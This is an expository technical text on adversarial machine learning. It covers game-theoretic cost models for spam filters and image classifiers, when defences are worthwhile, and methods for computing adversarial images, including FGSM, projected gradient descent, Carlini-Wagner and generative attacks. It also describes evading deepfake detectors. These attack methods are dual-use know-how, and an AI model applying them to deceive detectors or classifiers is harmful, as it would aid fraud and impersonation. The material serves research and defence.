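Neither player can know both payoffs until each outcome has a numerical value. Dalvi and colleagues assign these values term by term for spam filters, and their work is useful for judging the simpler accounts that researchers have since applied to images.

### Two payoff functions

The defender's payoff is an average over every input x and its true class y:

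U_D = Σ P(x, y) · [u_D(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

P(x, y) is how often input x occurs with true class y. A(x) is what the classifier receives, which is x unless the attacker has altered it, and C(A(x)) is the classifier's verdict. u_D is the value of that verdict to the defender, given the true class. Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i, and the inner sum runs over the features the classifier uses.

The attacker's payoff has the same shape:

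U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here u_A is the attacker's gain from the verdict, and W is the cost of turning x into A(x), summed over the individual changes.

Measuring costs hardly matter for spam, because a filter can read every word with little effort, so Dalvi and colleagues left that term untested. They expect it to matter in counter-terrorism, where measuring a feature can require staff and expensive equipment and intrude on the privacy of innocent people. Once a picture exists, reading its pixels also takes little effort. But the depth sensor that protects some phones against printed photographs does add a measuring cost.

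For their experiments, they chose these values:

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam let through | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate mail let through | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

Each added word lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, so a disguise that takes more than 20 words is not worthwhile. In another version, each character lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the limit is 200 characters. The game is not zero-sum, because the defender does not gain what the attacker loses by adding words, and blocking a legitimate message hurts the defender without helping the attacker.

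The defender's values also determine how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. Blocking pays if the odds that the message is spam exceed

(value of passing legitimate mail − value of blocking it) / (value of blocking spam − value of passing it)

With a penalty of 10 for a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, it is 500.5 to 1. Naive Bayes uses the natural logarithm of the odds, in which the contributions of separate words add up. On that scale the threshold rises from 1.7 to 6.2, so the higher penalty reduces the disguise every attacker needs by 4.5 units. Even against undisguised spam, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of missed messages from 94 to 165 out of 481, while the number of legitimate messages blocked fell from two to one.

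### The cheapest disguise

Suppose the filter would block x. The attacker has to remove the gap, which is the amount by which the log-odds of x exceed the threshold. Each possible change j removes gⱼ of log-odds and costs wⱼ. Let dⱼ be 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise solves

minimise Σ wⱼdⱼ, subject to Σ gⱼdⱼ ≥ gap(x)

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, and Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum-cost camouflage.

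The attacker's problem closely resembles the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of things to carry. The attacker can be seen as starting with all the possible changes and choosing which to leave out. Leaving out a change saves its cost, but the omitted changes must not add up to more log-odds than the attacker can do without. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and Dalvi and colleagues show that the attacker's problem is at least as hard.

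In practice, the attacker can get round this by rounding the log-odds to small units, such as tenths. Let F(i, r) be the lowest cost of removing r units using only the first i features. If each feature has one alternative value, the attacker either leaves feature i alone or changes it, so

F(i, r) = the smaller of F(i − 1, r) and F(i − 1, r − gᵢ) + wᵢ

The cost is zero once the remaining gap, r, is zero or less, and infinite if r is still positive when no features are left. This method, called dynamic programming, solves each smaller problem once and reuses the stored answer. The work grows at most in proportion to the number of units in the gap times the number of possible feature values. Finer units give a more accurate answer but take longer. In the spam experiments, the attacker's calculation took under 5 milliseconds per message when every word cost the same and about 500 milliseconds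 when longer words cost more. With equal costs, the attacker doesn't need dynamic programming and can add the most effective words first.

The attacker then uses the lowest-cost disguise if it costs less than the difference in value between acceptance and refusal. Otherwise, the attacker submits x unaltered.

### An example with four pixels

Imagine a classifier that adds up log-odds from four pixels, and a counterfeit that must lose 2.0 to be accepted.

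| Pixel | Log-odds removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 |

Changing a single pixel is not enough. Changing B and C removes 2.1 at a cost of 3, and every other sufficient set costs at least 4. The knapsack view gives the same answer. Changing all four pixels would remove 3.9 at a cost of 7, so the attacker can give up 1.9 of that. The highest-cost set of changes that fits within this limit is A and D, and skipping them saves 4, which leaves a cost of 3.

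The last step of the dynamic programme compares leaving pixel D alone with changing it. Removing 2.0 without changing D costs 3. Changing D leaves only 1.5 to remove through the other pixels, but the lowest-cost way to do that is still to change B and C, so the total would be 4. An attacker who gains 5 from acceptance therefore changes only B and C, for a net gain of 2.

Now suppose the defender adopts a stricter threshold, which raises the requirement to 3.0. The minimum cost of meeting it is 6, by changing either A, B and C or A, C and D. (An attacker who kept picking the pixel with the most log-odds per unit of cost would choose B, C and D, fall short, and then add A, for a total cost of 7.) Since 6 is more than 5, the attacker submits the image unaltered, and the classifier rejects it.

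Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms. A reduction of 1.0 divides the odds at which the classifier refuses an image by about 2.7. If the old limit was 5.5 to 1, the new one is about 2 to 1, and the classifier now wrongly refuses every valid image whose odds lie between the two. With the spam values above and a penalty of 10, each extra false alarm lowers the defender's utility by 11, and each extra counterfeit caught raises it by 2. The stricter threshold therefore benefits the defender if it catches more than 5.5 extra counterfeits for every extra false alarm. That depends on how many attackers had the resources to disguise their images under the old threshold but don't under the new one.

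The example works because changing one feature in naive Bayes does not alter what another contributes. In a neural network the pixels interact, so an attacker cannot add up their separate effects. The attacker still has to compare the cost of the disguise with the gain from it, however they find it.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

In a medical image, mistaking one benign tumour for another does little harm, but mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one can kill. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, give an image classifier a table of such costs. C(a, b) is the cost of answering a when the truth is b. Instead of returning the most probable class, the classifier returns the class with the lowest expected cost:

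expected cost of answering a = Σ C(a, b) · p(b | x)

With two classes, this is the same calculation that produced the spam filter's threshold.

The experiments use ImageNet, with 100 of the 1,000 classes chosen at random as "sensitive". The penalty is 1 for confusing two ordinary classes, 2 for confusing two sensitive classes, 5 for calling an ordinary object sensitive, and 200 for calling a sensitive object ordinary. When the choice is between one ordinary class and one sensitive class, the classifier should therefore choose the sensitive one if its probability exceeds 5/205, or about 2.4%.

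On unaltered images, the rule of least expected cost lowered the average cost from 6.47 to 2.38, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 61.2%. These numbers depend heavily on the chosen costs. A program that always returned the same sensitive class, whatever the image, would have an average cost of about 4.70, which is also lower than the ordinary rule's 6.47. Much of the improvement therefore comes from caution that would lower the average cost even if there were no attackers.

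Hartnett and colleagues tried three attacks on a network that had already undergone adversarial training. The attacker knows the network's parameters and the table of costs, and may change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. The first attack pushes the image towards a random wrong class, and the second towards the class that would make the mistake most costly. The third, a "maxi-min" attack they devised, raises the expected cost of the classifier's best available answer. It tries to make the network so uncertain that every answer is risky, rather than confident in a wrong class.

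Both players can also calibrate the network's confidence so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Hartnett and colleagues divided all the scores by 1.124 before the softmax, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the scores leaves the most probable class the same but can change which answer has the lowest expected cost.

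They treat the result as a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoff is the defender's average cost:

| Defender's rule | Random target | Costly target | Maxi-min | Maxi-min, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 8.44 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Least expected cost | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Least expected cost, calibrated | 3.21 | 3.25 | 3.38 | 3.39 |

The full game also includes calibrated versions of the two targeted attacks, which differ from the uncalibrated ones by at most 0.02. The average cost ranges from 8.43 to 13.97 when the defender returns the most probable class, and from 2.94 to 4.16 when the defender uses the uncalibrated rule of least expected cost. The calibrated maxi-min attack is the attacker's best move against every rule. The defender's best response is to calibrate too, so the game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises,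 with an average cost of 3.39.

Robust accuracy would rank these moves quite differently. Against the ordinary rule, the maxi-min attack left 60.1% of answers correct and the random targets only 57.0%, yet maxi-min did far more damage. At the equilibrium, the defender labels 46.2% of the altered images correctly, whereas the ordinary rule would get 61.3% right under the same attack but leave the defender with four times the losses.

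The evidence for the defender's choice of rule looks much stronger than the evidence for the attacker's choice of attack. The gap between 3.39 and 13.97 is far outside the margins of error, but the one between 3.38 and 3.39 is well within them, so the experiment does not show whether calibrating helps an attacker whose opponent has calibrated. The attacks in the table also took only ten gradient steps. When Hartnett and colleagues allowed 100 or 200, the attacks generally became stronger, but maxi-min became weaker relative to the other attacks against a defender who minimises expected cost. An attacker with full information has no reason to stop at ten steps, so they might prefer another attack.

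These attackers also pay nothing for an attack, so they never give up. That removes the decision that mattered most in the four-pixel example.

### How many attacks make a defence worthwhile

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, put the attacker's costs back into a game about images. They complain that most research ignores what attacks and defences cost, and tests classifiers with either no altered images or nothing else. In their model, each player pays a fixed cost to set up and a running cost per image, and receives a reward that depends on the result. An attacker's set-up cost might include stealing the network or training a substitute. If an attack succeeds with probability s, the attacker's payoff per altered image is

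R₊ · s − R₋ · (1 − s) − O

where R₊ is the gain from a success, R₋ the loss from a failure and O the cost of each attempt. Attacking pays if

s > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

If an attempt costs 1, a failure costs 4 and a success earns 20, the attacker needs to succeed more than about 21% of the time. The set-up cost doesn't affect this threshold because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays it whether or not they attack. They expect the required success rate to be close to zero in practice, since failed attempts seldom lead to punishment and computing time is cheap.

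Under this formula, the strongest attack is not always the best one. Suppose a success is worth 10 and a failure costs nothing. An attack that works 90% of the time but costs 5 per image earns 4 on average, while one that works half the time and costs 0.5 earns 4.5. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues that uses measured costs, finds that such cheap attacks can be rational, including some that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice, such as adding the same pattern to every image.

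The defender chooses between an ordinary network and a defended one. The ordinary network is more accurate on unaltered images by Δacc, and the defended network is more accurate on attacked images by Δrob. If a share ρ of all images comes from an attacker, the ordinary network gains (1 − ρ) · Δacc on the rest and loses ρ · Δrob on the attacked ones. The two balance at

ρ = Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

and the defence pays only above that share. This assumes that both networks cost the same to run and that every mistake is equally bad.

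Samsinger and colleagues apply the formula to two sets of published results on CIFAR-10, each from a different paper. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made adversarial training effective against attacks that take many small steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) made it much faster by reusing each batch of training images several times. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks with ordinary ones and provides a more recent pair of figures. In every case, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

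| Source of the figures | Ordinary network: unaltered / attacked | Defended network: unaltered / attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 95.2% / 3.5% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 15.7% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, each batch used twice | 95.0% / 0% | 91.5% / 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Bunzel, most robust network | 99.5% / 0% (assumed) | 93.6% / 75.3% | 7.3% |

For the first pair, Samsinger and colleagues report about 17%, but the published accuracies give 15.7%. The last pair compares the most robust network with the most accurate ordinary network of any design, assuming the ordinary network fails on every attacked image.

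Defences have improved, so fewer attacks are now needed to justify the best of them, though the average defended network needs more. Comparing Bunzel's averages with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design that fail under every attack gives a break-even share of about 12% on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

Samsinger and colleagues suggest that, realistically, as few as 1% of images may be attacked. At that rate, even the best network in the table would lower overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They conclude that a rational defender should leave the classifier undefended whenever the attacker can reach no more than the break-even share of images.

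That advice depends on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If a mistake on an attacked image costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

Δacc / (Δacc + k · Δrob)

For the most robust network, it falls from 7.3% to 0.8% when k is 10, and to 0.08% when k is 100. Large values of k are plausible. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach, so the loss may be orders of magnitude greater.

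Raff and colleagues nevertheless advise most companies against building a defended network. Their basic calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that the defended network is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a defence is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation favours the defence, because actual defences are much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. Even so, most defences lower accuracy by far more than the calculation allows.

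They also say that training a defended network can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Shafahi and colleagues measured a much smaller difference. Standard adversarial training took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary network, and their faster method took about as long as ordinary training. For small images at least, lost accuracy seems to be a bigger drawback than the extra training.

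Samsinger and colleagues' game can also have an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. For example, attacks on the network pair from Madry and colleagues succeed 96.5% of the time against the ordinary network and 54.2% against the defended one. If an attack is worthwhile only when it succeeds at least 70% of the time, then in equilibrium the defender uses the ordinary network 37% of the time, which makes the overall success rate exactly 70%, and the attacker alters 15.7% of all images. The defender would drop the defence if the attacker altered fewer images, and would always use the defended network if the attacker altered more, so that attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

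Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because a small change by one player makes the other switch to a single move. But this is true of any mixed-strategy equilibrium, including the fair coin toss between two classifiers. A more serious limitation is that both sides move at once. At this equilibrium, the defender classifies 80.8% of images correctly. If the defender instead installed the defended network first and let the attacker see it, attacking would no longer be worthwhile and accuracy would rise to 87.3%. The break-even formula takes the number of attacks as fixed, so it leaves out the value of deterring them.

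### Does pixel distance measure the attacker's cost?

Attackers in these image experiments have a perturbation budget rather than a price for each change. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, this is a binary cost, meaning that all changes within the budget cost the same and any change beyond it is impossible. They state that a game with such costs always has a Nash equilibrium, which can be computed in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. Even MNIST has far too many possible inputs for this to be practical.

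*Security Matters* (2018) points out that Lowd and Meek's spammer starts with a malicious message, and that each change is penalised according to how much it spoils the message's purpose. Two disguised emails may both pass the filter, but only one may still sell the product. In the usual image experiment, the attacker instead starts with a harmless picture, and the distance from it, which the budget limits, stands in for the risk that someone notices the change.

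Pixel distance is a poor measure even of how noticeable a change is. The usual distances raise the change in each pixel to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested these distances on people and found that no value of p fits what they notice, although p = 3 came closest among the measures tried. One reason, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), is that such distances treat all pixels alike, whereas people pay more attention to edges and other prominent parts of a picture.

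Weighting each pixel separately, as in the four-pixel example, would correct for this, but any cost summed over pixels would still be high for a barely visible shift of the whole picture. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) warns of the opposite error, in which an image stays close to the original by pixel distance but becomes unrecognisable or actually belongs to another class.

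Learned distances, which compare an image network's internal responses to the two pictures, do better in some tests. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between one such distance and how easily people noticed alterations, across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The 2019 behavioural study tested a distance of this general type and found that it did not fit. A distance that ranks attacks well by visibility may still be a poor guide to how visible the changes to a single image are. An attacker can also target the distance, because it is the output of a network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse such a measure's ranking of which images are alike, without changing people's opinions.

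Even a perfect measure of how visible an attack is would capture only one of its drawbacks for the attacker. Someone who unlocks a stolen phone with a photograph of its owner also has to pay for a print. A printed sticker on a hat can hide the wearer's face from a recognition system, but Raff and colleagues note that such an obvious sticker may draw more attention to the wearer.

Defenders can raise these other costs without changing the network. Raff and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card before giving access, or retraining regularly so that an attack soon stops working. They also recommend checking a random sample of the classifier's decisions by hand, which limits how common attacks can become before the defender notices. For example, if 1,000 random checks find no attacks, the defender can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.3% of inputs, provided the checkers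 would recognise an altered image. The defender can then compare that figure with the break-even share.

For an attacker with full information, the hardest step may be obtaining the model's parameters. Raff and colleagues argue that anyone able to do so usually has an easier way to reach the same goal. For example, an intruder who could alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. They therefore judge the probability of such attacks to be near zero for a typical company, though they did not measure it.

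The argument is weaker when the attacker already has the classifier. Raff and colleagues accept that a defended model is one of the few workable protections for antivirus software, which runs on customers' own computers. In one case, outsiders worked out which strings of text such a product trusted and added those strings to malicious files so that it would accept the files. An attacker doesn't even need to work out how an image network behaves from the finished product if its parameters are public.

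## How a counterfeit is computed from a known classifier

An attacker who knows the classifier can compute a best response before submitting anything. Suppose the attacker has an image x, wants the classifier to accept it as class t, and can add a change δ to its pixels. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

score of class t for (x + δ) − λ · size of δ

where λ is the price of one unit of change. The score is a substitute for the attacker's real gain, which is zero until class t overtakes the others and then jumps to its full value. A jump gives no hint of which way to move, whereas a score rises gradually. (Dalvi and colleagues' cheapest disguise solves the same problem for spam.) Image attacks usually fix one half of the problem. The attacker either sets a perturbation budget and raises the score as far as it allows, or insists on success and makes the change as small as possible.

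### A classifier that only adds up

A classifier might multiply each of the 784 pixels of a digit image by a weight, add up the results and accept the image if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In this example, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker's image has a total of −2, so the classifier rejects it.

A change of δᵢ in pixel i raises the total by wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε, brightening those with positive weights and darkening the rest:

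δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which raises the total by ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · 784 · 0.05 = 39.2ε

The image reaches the threshold at ε = 2/39.2, or about 0.051 per pixel, which is 13 grey levels out of 255.

The attacker may instead want the smallest Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best direction is then that of the weights themselves, and the distance to the threshold is

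2 / √(Σwᵢ²) = 2 / (0.05 · 28) ≈ 1.43

Because the weights here all have the same size, both calculations give the same image. With unequal weights, the Euclidean solution would change the heavily weighted pixels most. An attacker who minimizes the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes, would switch 40 pixels between black and white, producing an image at a Euclidean distance of about 6.3 from the original.

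These answers are exact if every pixel has room to change. If half the pixels are already as dark or as bright as they can get, the other half must change by 0.102. As in the four-pixel example, the attacker makes the change only if the benefit of acceptance exceeds the penalty for the change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this arithmetic to explain why changes too small to see can alter a label. With n pixels and weights of average size m, changing each pixel by ε raises the total by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. A classifier for such photographs may well have smaller weights, but even if they are small enough to keep the Euclidean distance at 1.43, spreading that distance evenly over all the numbers changes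 each by only 0.0028, which is less than one grey level.

In a test of the linear case, a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of unaltered images wrong. After the most damaging possible change of 0.25 per pixel, it got 99% wrong.

### One step and many steps

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but its gradient at an image gives the weights of the closest linear approximation there. Goodfellow and colleagues treat these as if they were the real weights and take a single step, which they call the fast gradient sign method:

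x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the network's error for the true class y, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. To make the network output a particular class t, the attacker computes the step for the error on t and subtracts it. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of test digits after one step, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read digits altered this much, because the originals are almost entirely black and white.

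They take the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the paper found that an image and its one-step counterfeit lie in different regions. It also found that the network bends more often along the gradient's direction than along a random one. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the target class's score changes mostly linearly along the line from an image to its counterfeit, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if the bends are numerous but slight. The linear account then explains why one step works so often and why it sometimes fails.

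Taking many small steps corrects for the bends. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image, and resets any pixel that has gone beyond the budget to the nearest permitted value:

next x = Π[x + α · sign(∇J(x, y))]

Here α is the size of a step and Π is the resetting, or projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that extra steps made the attack stronger against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from 95.6% under one step to 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

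This search may not find the worst image within the budget. To see how much it might miss, Madry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at images that were far apart but had nearly the same error. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but accept that a much worse image could exist where the search never reaches.

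### Trading distance against success

A fixed budget shows whether a counterfeit exists within a given distance, but an attacker who pays for distance wants the nearest one. Carlini and Wagner look for it by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest rival score − score of class t, −κ)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance. The scores are the network's outputs before the softmax. With κ = 0, f is positive while another class scores higher than class t and zero once t's score matches the highest of the others, which leaves only the distance to minimize. With a larger κ, the attacker continues until t's score exceeds every other score by at least κ.

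The constant c works like λ in reverse, since a higher c gives distance less weight relative to success. In the linear example, c = 1 moves the image by only 0.70, and the total rises by 0.98 instead of the required 2. From c ≈ 2.04 upwards, the minimum lies at the threshold, at the distance of 1.43 found earlier. Nobody knows the right value for a deep network in advance, so the attack searches for the smallest c that works by trying 20 values, halving the remaining range each time. If c is too large, the search takes the most direct way to raise the score and ignores the distance.

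"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" computes a counterfeit by minimising the size of the change to the image plus c times f, where f is a function that is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The paper tests seven versions of f, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best. Versions based on the softmax shares often did badly. When the network is confident, its shares barely respond to small changes in the image, so c must be very large for the search to make progress. Closer to the counterfeit, the shares respond strongly, and the same c is far too large. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the paper writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

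The attack succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, the average distance was 1.36 for the easiest target class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. All three are less than the distance of 2.83 between a similar 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in the same collection. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding averages were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51. Another version of the attack limits the largest change to any pixel. For random targets on MNIST, it needed an average change of 0.16, while the one-step method succeeded only 42% of the time and needed an average of 0.26 in those cases. On ImageNet, changing the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to produce any chosen label, as the linear arithmetic would suggest for images with so many pixels.

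### Images made from nothing

Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and computed the smallest change that would give it each digit's label. None of the results is recognisable as a digit. (The network already labelled the black image "1", so that label needed no change at all.)

An attacker who has no original to preserve needs no penalty for changing it, so λ is zero and only the score counts. The linear classifier's total keeps rising as the image moves in the direction of the weights, so the highest scores are at the limits of the pixel range, far from any real digit. It is therefore easy to produce meaningless images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit network, which gave some digit a share above 50% for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. (About half the values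 in that noise were negative, which no stored pixel can be.) Of these false positives, 45.3% were classified as 5 and none as 8. To get a chosen class, they added one gradient step to the noise and drew fresh noise if that failed. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

They considered it excessive to use an evolutionary search for this, as Nguyen and colleagues had, except perhaps on ImageNet. The search keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, randomly alters one of them, and uses the result to replace the image for any class in which it scores higher. It therefore needs only the network's outputs. It makes the noise-like images by altering individual pixels, and the regular ones by altering a small formula that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce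 symmetry and repetition. Nguyen and colleagues also tried using the network's parameters to compute a gradient, which they followed from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added until the network was 99.99% confident. The resulting images were still mostly unrecognisable.

The regular images show what the network responds to. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many of the images repeat such a fragment, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. A network that relied on an object's overall shape should become less confident when the fragment appears too many times.

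Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class did not help on MNIST. After 15 rounds of retraining, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class. It had learned to detect the technique, so the improvement may not carry over to images made in another way.

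All these searches start afresh for every image or run. Network inversion instead can train a second network, the generator, to produce images that get a chosen output. Suhail and Sethi trace inversion back to work on digit recognition in 1990. For their "Confidently Classified Counterfeits" (2025), the generator receives random numbers and a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other. The classifier stays fixed while training adjusts the generator to minimise

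a₁ · KL divergence + a₂ · cross-entropy + a₃ · cosine similarity + a₄ · orthogonality loss

where a₁ to a₄ are weights. Cross-entropy is −log pₖ, which falls to zero as the classifier's share for the chosen class k approaches one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's whole list of shares is from the one-hot vector. For an exact one-hot vector this also works out as −log pₖ, so the first two terms amount to a single term with a larger weight. The cosine term penalises generated images whose features point in similar directions, so that the generator does not keep making the same picture. The orthogonality term penalises overlap between features, measured by multiplying them with one another, and also encourages variety.

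The training objective has no term for distance from the training data, although the paper's definition of a counterfeit includes that distance. The paper shows example images for all ten classes of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, which small networks classify with near-perfect confidence. These scores are unsurprising, given how confidently networks classify plain noise. The paper reports no success rate, models no game and tests no defence. Once trained, the generator can produce new counterfeits with little further computation, which is an advance over searching for each one separately.

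### Searching among realistic images

A person looking at any of these patterns would notice that something was wrong. To get past a human check as well, the attacker can restrict the search to realistic images. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, train a generator g on real images, so that it turns a class s and a short list of random numbers z into a picture of that class. They then hold the generator fixed and adjust z to minimise

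−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (drift of z from its starting point) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

The first term pushes the classifier under attack, f, towards the wrong class t. The last term keeps a second classifier, c, predicting the true class s, so people are more likely to see s too. The middle term penalises moving z more than a small distance from a random starting point, because otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The penalty now depends on changes to z, not to pixels.

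Song and colleagues tried this on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. Mathematical proofs guarantee that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can fool one classifier on at most 35% of training images and the other on at most 5.8%. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier misread, accepting any wrong label, and showed each image to five people. The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of cases for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. Generated 1s were the least convincing, at 48.3% and 57.3%. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to existing images, and these images were generated from scratch.

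Newer attacks use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that begin with a real picture and run the model backwards to find a code from which the model would recreate it. The attacker then passes the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps to adjust the code, with an extra term to preserve the picture's structure. Other attacks apply the same idea to face recognition, for example by transferring make-up onto a face.

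The attacker can also steer an image towards the wrong label while a diffusion model generates it, as *ScoreAdv* (2025) does at each denoising step. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this guidance can come from the gradient of a substitute classifier, so the attacker does not always need the target's parameters. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) works without those parameters and needs only 3 to 20 denoising steps, where earlier methods typically took hundreds. This makes it ten times as fast as existing diffusion attacks.

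Realism remains hard to measure. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe looking right and fooling the classifier as conflicting aims, and warn that a search may spoil the picture to raise its success rate. This happens whenever the search's measure of realism gives too small a penalty for damage that people would notice.

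### Passing as a real photograph

If an image's validity depends on its origin, a generated portrait submitted as a photograph is a counterfeit, however convincing it looks. Detectors try to catch such images by looking for traces that generators leave in the pixels. The attacker only needs to disturb those traces and does not have to change what the picture shows.

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that was trained on images from only one generator but worked well on images from many. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means that the detector nearly always rates the real image as more likely to be generated.

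| Attack | What the attacker knew | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the lowest bit of pixel values | Parameters | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Add a visible patch covering 1% of the image | Parameters | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Use one altered setting inside the generator for every face | Parameters | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Fool a home-made detector and submit the same images | General type of detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

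Half of the generated images passed as real after the attacker flipped the lowest bit in 1% of their pixels. Making half of the real photographs pass as generated took changes to almost 7% of their pixels. Reducing an ImageNet classifier of the same design to chance took changes more than 16 times as large. The home-made detector in the last row had an AUC of only 0.85, so an attacker without the parameters did not need a good copy.

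If a detector catches 90% of generated portraits, an attacker who can use any convincing face for a false profile can keep uploading new ones until one passes, without computing anything. This takes ten faces on average. Carlini and Farid add that the defender sometimes moves last, for example when a fact-checker examines old news photographs knowing how forgers worked at the time. On social media, however, a post has most of its effect within hours, before the defender can respond.

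Later detectors have done little better against an attacker with full knowledge. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven of them, altering both real and generated images by up to 16 levels out of 255. The detectors' AUCs, which had been between 0.73 and 0.99, fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. When the attacker did not have the target but attacked the other six detectors together, the AUCs fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Attacking a single substitute was less reliable. Images made against detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, left two detectors of a different design with AUCs of 0.93 or above. The permitted changes were large, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe them as invisible. None of the seven detectors had been adversarially trained, so the results do not show how well a detector with that training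 would resist the attack.

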